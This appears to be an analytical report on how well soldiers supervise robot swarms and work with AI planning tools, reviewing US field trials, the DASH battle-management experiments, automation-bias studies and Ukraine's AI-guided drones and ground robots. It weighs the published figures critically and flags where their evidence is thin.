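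Sensors recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. An experimenter also asked the commanders to rate their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) showed overload. The paper gives 3.2%, apparently from dividing by the normal estimates alone. Overload was more common in some periods. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the team tried to launch all 91 real vehicles at once and keep as many as possible moving. Over the next 35 minutes, the commander was overloaded 16% of the time.

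The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when almost nothing was flying. The radio network kept failing, and the commander was trying to get orders through to simulated vehicles after a restart. The number of machines is therefore a poor guide to workload by itself, because a few unresponsive machines can require more attention than dozens working normally.

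The "Yes!" needs qualifying, because no single commander had 100 real vehicles moving at once in any of the measured shifts. The commander on 16 November sent out 103 different vehicles after the visitors left, but some were simulated. On the day with the most real vehicles, two commanders shared the work. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017, so they knew its faults far better than a newly trained soldier would.

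The workload figures are also rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues filled in the visual workload with an average from a model of a different task, which is a serious gap for a job that people do mainly by sight. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift, and the software had been trained on data from people supervising one simulated aircraft. These faults did not obviously make the workload look too low, since the commanders usually rated their own workload below the software's estimates. The study is good evidence that an expert can manage a very large group of robots for up to about three hours, but the 3.1% is not a reliable estimate of how often a soldier would be overloaded.

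### Control software for mixed fleets

The Fort Campbell team chose its five types of robot and wrote the software to suit them. Armed forces, however, have to combine machines from many manufacturers, each with its own controls, and the Replicator program had trouble finding software that could do this.

Several companies now offer systems that let one person supervise many machines. Swarm Aero (2026) reports that at a 2026 US Navy exercise in Florida, one operator used its Legion program to control seven different air and sea platforms through a single interface. The operator followed targets from first detection to damage assessment, and all three live shots hit. Three shots are little evidence of reliability, since a system that hits only half the time would still hit all three one time in eight. The company's chief executive speaks of one operator commanding "dozens" of machines, but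 its results from Florida list seven platforms and dozens of sensors. Swarm Aero also published no measure of the operator's workload.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit opened a more demanding test in January 2026. Companies are competing for up to $100 million to build an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one person direct a mixed fleet by voice, text or touch. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the rounds get harder and that companies that fail one drop out. Evaluators test each product live and consider whether it reduces the operator's workload. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends.

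Speaking an order is quicker than working through menus, but the operator still has to check that the software understood it. That check is part of the interaction time, so fan-out will rise by less than it would from the faster input alone. In the earlier example, cutting each intervention from 15 seconds to 5 would raise fan-out from 7 to 19, but adding a 10-second check of the plan would bring it back to 7.

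One operator may be able to supervise more one-way attack drones than drones of other types because they don't have to return. Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy* describes a demonstration planned for autumn 2026 in which one operator would control a swarm of LUCAS drones running Hivemind. The drones need little attention on the way, but the operator may struggle if many of them find targets in the same minute.

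British trials have used fewer machines than those at Fort Campbell, but for longer. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency, has given the British Army a test swarm of eight uncrewed aircraft. Dstl reports that the Army has completed eight weeks of experiments with the swarm and plans more in 2026 and 2027. BlueBear, which Saab owns, and a consortium of British companies developed competing versions of it. Soldiers fly the aircraft, and eight weeks gives them time to find faults that would not appear in a short demonstration. Dstl's announcement does not include workload figures or the number of operators.

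### Soldiers, drones and ground robots

Some army exercises include an opponent. Project Flytrap, held in Lithuania in spring 2026, set American and allied units against each other with drones, jammers and anti-drone defences, and involved nearly 1,000 people. Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026) reports that soldiers sometimes massed tens of drones at a time to pin down the other side. The US Army also applied a common set of testing standards for the first time, to more than 20 systems, which should make it easier to compare products. But each of the massed drones may have had its own pilot, so a count of the operators is needed to tell whether the exercise is evidence about fan-out.

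In November 2026, the US Army held a live-fire demonstration in Germany that combined coordinated drone strikes, armed ground vehicles and existing missile systems. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Army is using such work to evaluate options for future formations. Live fire is a good test of whether the weapons and radio links work together, but a weaker test of supervision because range safety rules limit how much events can surprise the operator.

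One person will probably be able to direct fewer ground robots than drones. A drone can fly above buildings, but a ground vehicle meets kerbs, steps and ditches. Olsen and Goodrich explain that neglect time falls as obstacles become denser. At Fort Campbell, one commander described the effort of getting ground vehicles into exactly the right position to disable a device. The other commander found it painstaking to place waypoints within two feet of a target. A plan for one soldier to direct several scout vehicles therefore needs its own trial, on ground as rough as the vehicles would face in war.

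### What breaks first

At Fort Campbell, communications failed first, and the failures then used up the commander's attention. The robots needed a clear line of sight to a base station and lost contact inside buildings. At one point their position reports were at least half a minute late, and a commander who had to keep issuing orders described this as "flying blind". These were ordinary technical faults, and an enemy would add jamming.

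Losing machines may not immediately reduce an operator's workload. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked them to name the colour of one that vanished. People tended to report a higher workload after the number of drones fell by two than when it stayed the same. When the number jumped by eight or more, their accuracy dropped. The participants were members of the public doing a simple online task, so the result may not hold for trained operators. If it does, an operator who has just lost two drones to enemy fire will need a moment before taking on new work.

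Confirming targets could become the tightest limit on how many machines one person can supervise, and OFFSET mostly avoided the problem. Its robots read printed tags, which software matched to a list, so the commander seldom had to judge whether a shape was a soldier or a civilian. Adams and colleagues accept that less reliable recognition could raise the workload. Live video might help a person check, but the team had found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the network could not carry much data. Suppose 100 drones each report one possible target every ten minutes, and a person needs 20 seconds to check each report. Each minute would then bring ten reports that take 200 seconds to check, which is full-time work for more than three people.

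People on the ground also have to support the machines. The drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and team members changed them by hand. Keeping 80 drones in the air on 15-minute batteries would take more than five changes a minute. Others watched for safety, and one person had to walk through the launch area with a device that revived "disabled" drones. At Flytrap, soldiers printed replacement parts in the field. The ratio of one commander to a hundred robots therefore covers only command, and a force that based its staffing on it would have too few people.

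Field trials rarely show whether the larger swarm did the job better, because nobody repeats the mission with fewer machines or more operators. At Fort Campbell, the shift with two commanders came closest to such a comparison. One felt that sharing the work lowered their workload, while the other felt that the extra coordination raised it, and the sensors recorded only the first commander. Olsen and Goodrich describe finding the limit directly by running the same task with more and more robots until adding another no longer improves the result. This takes many runs under similar conditions, but at Fort Campbell the wind, the network and the mission plan changed between shifts.

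## Controlled experiments on how well people and AI perform together

Researchers can run the same task with and without the machines in a laboratory or a wargame, which they can't do in most field trials. Across hundreds of experiments, people have usually done better with AI than without it, but the pair has usually done worse than the better of the two alone. Most of this evidence comes from civilian tasks. The main military series, the US Air Force's DASH experiments, has produced striking figures on the software's performance but very few on how well people perform when using it.

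### Human alone, AI alone, and both

A good experiment gives the same task to a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines "augmentation" as the team beating the unaided person, and "synergy" as the team beating both the person and the AI alone. The usual argument for teaming, that people and machines have complementary strengths, is a claim about synergy. Many experiments test only for augmentation, and a team can pass that test while performing worse than the AI alone.

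In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Together they were right 69% of the time, which was 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone.

When the person has the last word, the arithmetic is:

Team accuracy = AI accuracy + AI errors the person corrects − correct AI answers the person overrules

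Suppose people overruled the AI on 20 of 100 reviews. For the number of correct answers to fall from the AI's 73 to 69, they must have corrected 8 errors and changed 12 correct answers to wrong ones (73 + 8 − 12 = 69). With only two possible answers, overruling the AI improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements.

The same researchers used the same design to test how well people identify birds in photographs, with an AI as accurate as the one in the previous experiment. This time people did better than the AI, and the two together did better than either alone.

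| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Compared with human | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The possible gains were large in both tasks. If the person and the AI made mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 12% of the reviews (0.45 × 0.27) and 5% of the birds (0.19 × 0.27). Someone who always knew which to believe would then score 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. The bird team came close to that limit, while the review team scored lower than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

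The right comparison depends on whether a force could use the AI alone. If law or policy requires a person to approve every strike, augmentation is the test to use. But a force could let software route supply trucks or sort images unaided, so adding a person to those jobs has to improve on what the software does alone.

### The 2024 baseline and newer models

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality, so they converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, human-AI teams performed better than people working alone by 0.64,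 but worse by 0.23 than the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better.

Those averages combine very different cases. When the AI was better alone, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54, but when the human was better alone, the team outperformed the human by 0.46. Teams did worse than their stronger member when they chose among fixed options (−0.27). They seemed to do better when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference.

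The test for synergy is slightly harsh because it compares the team with whichever member scored better, which is known only after the scores are in. Some of those members will have scored better by luck, and a commander choosing a system before a war does not know which will do better. This probably explains little of the teams' shortfall where the AI was clearly stronger. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither member can do alone, which is a more serious limit for military use. For example, a pilot cannot fly a fighter and steer two other jets by hand, and the jets cannot set the mission's goals, so there may be no score for either working alone.

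The AI in those experiments was mostly older. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update restricted to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found and read the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams beat unaided people by 0.53 but fell short of their better member by 0.35.

The shortfall is calculated from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Without eight unusual experiments, it shrinks to 0.20. Teams still fall short with newer models, but the margins of error in 2024 and 2026 overlap, so the figures do not show that teams have become worse. Better AI could make synergy harder to reach. In the newer data, the AI alone clearly outperformed people on decision tasks, and in the earlier data, teams lost most when the AI was stronger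 than the people.

The update also casts doubt on the most encouraging result of 2024. Teams again beat unaided people by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger member, but not when the human was stronger. Gains like the one in the bird experiment may therefore be less common with generative AI.

Dividing the work looks more promising. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave the person and the AI separate parts of a task. In the update, teams that divided the work did better against both standards. Explanations, which had seemed useless in the 2024 analysis, were also associated with larger gains over unaided people. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test because they ran many comparisons without correcting for this, and studies that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

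AI agents did the analysis, so it could contain undetected mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different company recheck samples. Its decisions matched 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the later ones, and it found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose data it checked. The restriction to peer-reviewed papers is probably a bigger limitation. Publication takes time, so many of the models in these experiments are weaker than those available in December 2026, and the restriction excludes military trials known only from press releases.

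Some newer experiments find that adding people helps. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) found that mixed groups of people and AI agents averaged 87.8 on a creative search task, compared with 65.3 for groups made up only of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 64.1 for groups made up only of OpenAI's GPT 5.1. Groups combining the two models scored 72.8, so variety accounted for less than half of the gain. A staff looking for unusual plans might benefit in the same way, but the experiment offers little evidence on whether a person should overrule software that has labelled a radar.

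### The first two DASH rounds

DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each round, programmers from several companies and one Air Force team spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building planning tools. Battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to tasks, then use the tools in a simulated fight.

American and Canadian personnel took part in the first round in April 2025. They worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) presents the results as evidence of both faster and better decisions. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that with AI the staff decided seven times as fast, dealt with twice as many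 problems and found three times as many valid solutions. The machine's answers contained about as many errors as people's. The experiment did test augmentation, but the AI run came second, after the staff had practised on a similar problem. Having some crews start with the AI would have separated the effect of the software from the effect of practice.

DASH 2, held that summer, focused on choosing the best available weapon for each target. According to the Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the tools answered in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Their accuracy was "on par" with people's.

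Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, described the same experiment less favorably in September 2025. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports him saying that the AI wrote ten plans in about eight seconds while the staff took 16 minutes to write three, but that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of the software picking a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Claude attributed the errors to the two-week deadline and expected later versions to do better. Both accounts can be true, since the human plans may have contained just as many mistakes.

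Subtle errors add work because someone has to look for them. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is an average of 300 per problem. According to the official account, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, 90 of the 300 would be invalid, and no staff could read all 300 in the middle of a battle.

Claude's smaller numbers lead to a similar problem. If checking a plan takes more than about 95 seconds, a staff that checks all ten AI plans will finish later than one that writes three by hand:

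(16 minutes − 8 seconds) ÷ 10 plans ≈ 95 seconds a plan

The first staff would still have more plans to choose from, and it could save time by checking only the most promising. But the 400-fold speedup that Breaking Defense calculated from Claude's figures applies only to writing the plans.

### DASH 3 and its missing figure

DASH 3, held in September 2025, required fuller plans that included the supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes. Six companies, an Air Force software team and personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

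The 48% comes from a difficult test, so it does not mean that half of the plans written in an ordinary headquarters would fail. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and one hour to solve them. Most participants knew air operations, but some tasks involved protecting a drifting warship or investigating a strange electronic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone also had to use unclassified approximations of the networks and performance data they normally work with.

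Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of how well each missile and jammer worked. Unlike the software, people forgot or misremembered some of this under pressure. The company behind the 97% tool had also standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. In a war, new reports would arrive all the time, and someone would have to repeat that work or build software to do it. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers added airfield closures and delays by hand. Weather was the reason the plan Claude cited from DASH 2 was bad, so an easier test may partly explain the improvement from one round to the next.

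The comparison is between the best of several tools and people's overall result. The average tool may have done much worse, and the best may have been partly lucky. Neither account states how many plans the 48% and 97% are based on, who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which came from software.

More importantly, no score has been published for people using the tools, although DASH is supposed to be about teaming. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If people improved the weaker plans and left the good ones alone, the team could have beaten the software. If they rewrote sound plans under time pressure, the final score could have been below 97%, as happened with the hotel reviews. The second outcome is a serious possibility because teams in the 2024 analysis tended to do worse than the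 AI alone when the AI outperformed people, as it did here by 97% to 48%.

Writing the plan is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for turning a problem into an executable plan. If every step were 97% reliable and errors were independent, all 13 would be right only 67% of the time (0.97¹³). People could catch some of the errors, and some steps may be easier than writing the plan. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

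### The 2026 rounds

The Air Force began joining the steps in May 2026, in an experiment called MASH. The tools recommended actions against a target, ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and added the support the chosen ones would need. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes software that let tools from different companies exchange data behind a single interface. This is useful progress towards fielding because a headquarters could replace a weak tool without buying a whole new system or retraining staff on a new display.

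There is less evidence about performance. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task a week earlier, but could complete five or six with the tool. By then, the team had also had a week of practice, with the programmers sitting behind it and fixing problems as they came up. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the analysis was still under way and early trends showed much faster decisions, but he gave no figure for how many of the plans were viable.

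*DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, Air Combat Command) describes a further DASH round in July, which included runs with and without the companies' tools. Software measured both in real time, and the rules of engagement changed partway through the scenario. This design is better for measuring how much AI helps people than a contest between people and software, but the article gives no results.

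| Round | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | used as the baseline | errors on par with people's | seven times as fast, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, not all viable | no separate score |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | about 19 minutes, 48% viable | under a minute, best tool 97% viable | no score |
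| MASH, May 2026 | one task in 50–60 minutes, by one captain's account | no score | five or six tasks in that time, by the same account |
| DASH, July 2026 | measured, no figures given | no score | measured, no figures given |

No round has a published quality score in all three columns. DASH is good evidence that software can write plausible plans very quickly, and reasonable evidence that staffs get more work done with it. It does not yet show that they make better final decisions.

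### When the advice is wrong

A team's score depends heavily on what people do when the AI makes a mistake. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Each person did this ten times, with no advice in some rounds as a control. The adviser was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and the advice was wrong half the time.

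People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so the advice contradicted about half of the first answers. If people switched only when the advice contradicted their first answer, they switched in nearly half of those cases.

People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch answers on an AI's advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot strike a better balance. For a military force, this would mean that a one-hour introduction to a new tool could do more harm than good. The differences are small, though, and the sample included few experts. Only 25 of some 9,000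 respondents got full marks on the two knowledge questions.

The experiment is also a weak test of automation bias, because switching was often reasonable. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, people correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser with "extensive testing and training", and could not have known that its advice was no better than a coin toss. A trained operator who can recognise aircraft would have more reason to keep their own answer.

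In a follow-up using the same task, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and showed better calibrated trust, meaning that their reliance on the AI was closer to what its reliability justified. Their military training and courses on AI may be the reason, but the study cannot prove it, because the cadets were volunteers from a single course and took the survey in May 2025, about two years after the public did. Using chatbots in the meantime could have changed how anyone responds to an AI's advice.

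Other studies differ on whether people trust machines too much or too little. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people in two simulated exercises on telling enemy fighters from civilians reversed their judgements when an AI agent disagreed at random. Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, were much more sceptical. Several wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, even when they agreed with its advice. People may well accept a machine's advice about what is in a picture but not about what is right. However, the comments in the second study record what participants thought of the adviser, and people can still be influenced by a machine they distrust.

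### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Very few of the published experiments resemble military work. Of the 54 that Hughes and Habli reviewed, only seven were about aviation, the military or space, and these included a moon-landing game and spacecraft maintenance. The closest to combat were two on reconnaissance photography and one search-and-destroy mission in a commercial video game. In 34 of the 54, one person worked with one AI. Some of the others added people and some added AIs, but none added both. A squadron or a headquarters will have several of each, and the experiments do not cover what happens when two officers receive conflicting advice from two programs.

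Automation bias may be weaker among professionals than laboratory studies suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on AI that explains its output and found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their real work. Many of the nine paid online workers to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and those workers had more to gain from finishing quickly than from checking the AI's output.

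The bias could also be stronger in service than in the laboratory. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the aircraft experiment, half of the advice was wrong. With a tool like the best one in DASH 3, an officer would see about 32 good plans for every bad one, and might stop checking closely after an uneventful month. Expertise and high stakes help against carelessness, but they do not make rare errors easier for a tired officer to spot. An experiment could test this by giving experienced staff a very reliable tool for several weeks, longer than a two-week sprint allows, and planting a few subtle errors.

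The broad finding that people do better with AI than without it probably transfers to military planning, since it holds across two large sets of experiments with different kinds of AI and agrees with the first DASH round. The warning against giving the weaker member the final say probably applies too, at least for well-defined choices such as matching weapons to targets. For those choices, a force may do better by dividing the work than by having an officer approve everything. For example, software could check every plan against the weather forecast and the sensor tables, while people judge whether the target matters and what the enemy might do next.

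The specific percentages do not carry over to other tools or conditions. The 97% figure comes from one tool working with clean data, and the published accounts of DASH mention no opponent feeding the software false reports. The Air Force could answer part of the remaining question without another experiment, because its researchers collected data on the operators' performance and workload during DASH 2. If those records include how often people changed the AI's recommendations and whether the changes were improvements, they would show whether the staff raised or lowered the software's score.

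## Drones and ground robots in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more observations of uncrewed systems than any experiment. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, and in October 2026 their ground robots made about 1,000 trips a day. But the war has no control group, and the people who count the results often have a stake in them.

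### How a guided attack drone works

The most common Ukrainian-built attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot wearing video goggles flies into the target. The pilot needs a radio link until impact, but hills and buildings often block it during the final descent. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes portable Russian jammers that cut the link within 200–300 metres of a valuable vehicle.

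Terminal guidance is software on the drone that takes over for this last stretch. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used kits, the pilot flies to the area while watching a reading of how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the signal gets too weak, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through the jamming. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it and locks on, and the software steers the drone into it. If the link still works, the pilot can nudge the drone towards thinner armour. Without that correction, the drone will probably hit a tank, but not a particular part of it.

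A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, costs $50 to $100. One algorithm follows the target in the video while another flies the drone. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the module takes over for the last 400–500 metres, so the pilot can lock on before the drone comes within range of a small jammer. It helps less against a jammer that reaches several kilometres, because the pilot has to see the target before locking on.

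Software can now do more of the pilot's job. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps describes longer-range drones that can find a vehicle, recognise its type and attack it without an operator, which lets the unit launch several at once. The officer first said that a person "usually" makes the final decision, then that corps policy reserves that decision for the operator. Human control over attacks on some targets therefore depends only on policy.

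### Hit rates with and without guidance

The most widely quoted figures come from CSIS, which estimates that guidance raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimates come from interviews rather than flight records. Several people in different Ukrainian units and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the equipment. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time without guidance. If guidance also brought them to 70–80%, their hit rate would rise by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, compared with 3.5 to 8 for ordinary pilots, so guidance may be most useful to a force that has to train pilots quickly.

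Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, gives a more careful count from one Ukrainian team, with which he volunteered for six months and whose drones had no guidance. In 43% of the team's sorties, the drone hit the right target and exploded, which was his definition of success. When he included missions that the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming, the rate fell to 20–30%. These figures imply that the team declined between 43 and 115 requests for every 100 sorties it flew. Both ways of calculating the success rate are valid, and the people CSIS interviewed may have used either.

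Jajcay's log allows a rough check on the claims for guidance. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of his team's sorties. If guidance had saved all those drones, and each had then hit and exploded, the success rate would have been 74%, within the CSIS range of 70–80%. With real guidance, the rate would have been lower, because jamming would have stopped some drones before the pilot saw a target, and in about 10% of sorties the drone hit but the warhead failed. The CSIS figure therefore probably describes drones that get as far as locking on, or teams with more reliable equipment.

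Ukraine ran a standard test in September 2026. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes how seven companies had up to three attempts each to fly a drone 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company needed two hits to pass, and six passed. If a drone hits with probability *p*, its chance of passing is:

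*p*² × (3 − 2*p*)

A drone that hits its target 50% of the time would pass the test 50% of the time, and one that hits 75% of the time would pass 84% of the time. Six of the seven companies passed, which is about what a 75% hit rate would produce. That agrees with CSIS, but seven companies are a small sample, and the ministry's description of the test does not mention jamming.

| Result | Who supplied it | What they counted |
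|---|---|---|
| 10–20% without guidance, 70–80% with it | soldiers and companies, to CSIS | estimates that interviewees agreed on |
| 43% without guidance | Jajcay | sorties flown, with a hit and an explosion |
| 20–30% without guidance | Jajcay | the same hits, as a share of all requests |
| 10 hits in the first 10 launches with guidance | test data, via RBC-Ukraine | launches of one company's module |
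| 6 of 7 companies passed | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence | at least two hits in three attempts on a test range |

The growth in Ukraine's use of AI-guided drones is clearer than the gain in their accuracy. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of that year's total. Janes (2026), citing a defence source, reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 of one guided type, the American-made Hornet, in the three months to September 2026, and that most Hornet strikes relied on AI. The ministry says successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but launching ten times as many guided drones could produce that increase without any gain in accuracy.

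*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) argues that guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. That is probably true for small jammers, but the Azov officer estimated that jamming makes up only about 10% of the effort to stop drones. Russian forces also hang nets, post people with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads and paint trucks in patterns meant to confuse the software.

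### Interceptor drones

Ukraine also uses drones to bring down other drones, mainly the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia now builds itself. Russia launched more than 41,500 of them in the first seven months of 2026, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026). A basic interceptor drone costs $1,000 to $2,000, while a missile fired from an F-16 costs about $1 million.

The operator steers the simplest interceptor drones all the way to the target. Gândul's *Ucraina pregătește introducerea dronelor interceptoare autonome împotriva Shahed-urilor rusești* (2026) describes a more automated system that Ukraine has tested in combat near Kharkiv. The operator selects a target on a screen and orders the attack, but does none of the flying. The interceptor then calculates its path, identifies the Shahed and homes in on it. Intercepting a Shahed is easier to automate than attacking a vehicle,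 because the sky is less cluttered than a road and a Shahed has nobody on board. The software must still avoid mistaking a friendly aircraft for a Shahed.

Published interception rates combine the results of fighters, missiles, guns, jamming and drones, so they do not show how well interceptor drones work. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that in the last full week of November 2026, Ukraine stopped 77% of jet-powered Shaheds and 91% of slower drones, including decoys. Nearly 60% of the drones Russia launched that week were jet-powered. Ukraine's first competition for interceptors, in April 2024, called for a design that could catch targets flying at up to 150 km/h, and many of the resulting models are now too slow.

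From 14 to 24 October 2026, restrictions disrupted Starshield, the American military satellite service that many fast interceptors depend on. The disruption gives some idea of how much these interceptors contribute. Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție* cites an estimate by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, that Ukraine's interception rate fell from 77% to about 74%. If interceptors had been making most of the interceptions and could not fly without Starshield, the rate should have fallen much further. Other defences may have filled the gap, or many interceptors may have kept working.

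### Ground robots on the supply run

Experts at the London and Washington workshops expected uncrewed resupply to be feasible by 2030, and Ukraine already does it every day. Drones have made the last kilometres before the front too dangerous for trucks, so soldiers used to carry much of the supplies on foot. *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026) puts a robot's usual load at 200–300 kilograms.

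| | January 2026 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions | 7,511 | 14,059 | 31,398 |
| Units using ground robots | 117 | 230 | no figure |
| Missions per unit | 64 | 61 | no figure |

The mission totals come from LB.ua's *Наземні роботи Сил оборони вперше виконали понад 30 тисяч місій за місяць* (2026) and add up to about 171,000 for the ten months to October. Units log each trip in DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield-management system, and staff at Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster, verify it. Units then receive points that they can exchange for equipment. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) reports that this system began only in December 2025, when 82 units joined in two weeks. Some of the growth in early 2026 may therefore reflect increased reporting. From January to May, the number of units grew slightly faster than the number of missions. Missions then more than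 doubled again in five months, a rise that reporting alone is unlikely to explain.

If every October mission had delivered 250 kilograms, the total would have been about 250 tonnes a day, or 25 ten-tonne truckloads for the whole front. Robots have therefore taken over only part of the last stretch of the supply route, though in some units they do most of that work. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that they handle up to 90% of deliveries in one regiment, and that the 3rd Assault Brigade's robotic deliveries rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons in January 2026.

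President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the military to field at least 50,000 ground robots in 2026, according to the Milwaukee Independent (2026). The plan was to contract 25,000 by the end of June. *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that the total was "more than 22,000" by 20 August. That is behind schedule but nearly twice the number for all of 2025.

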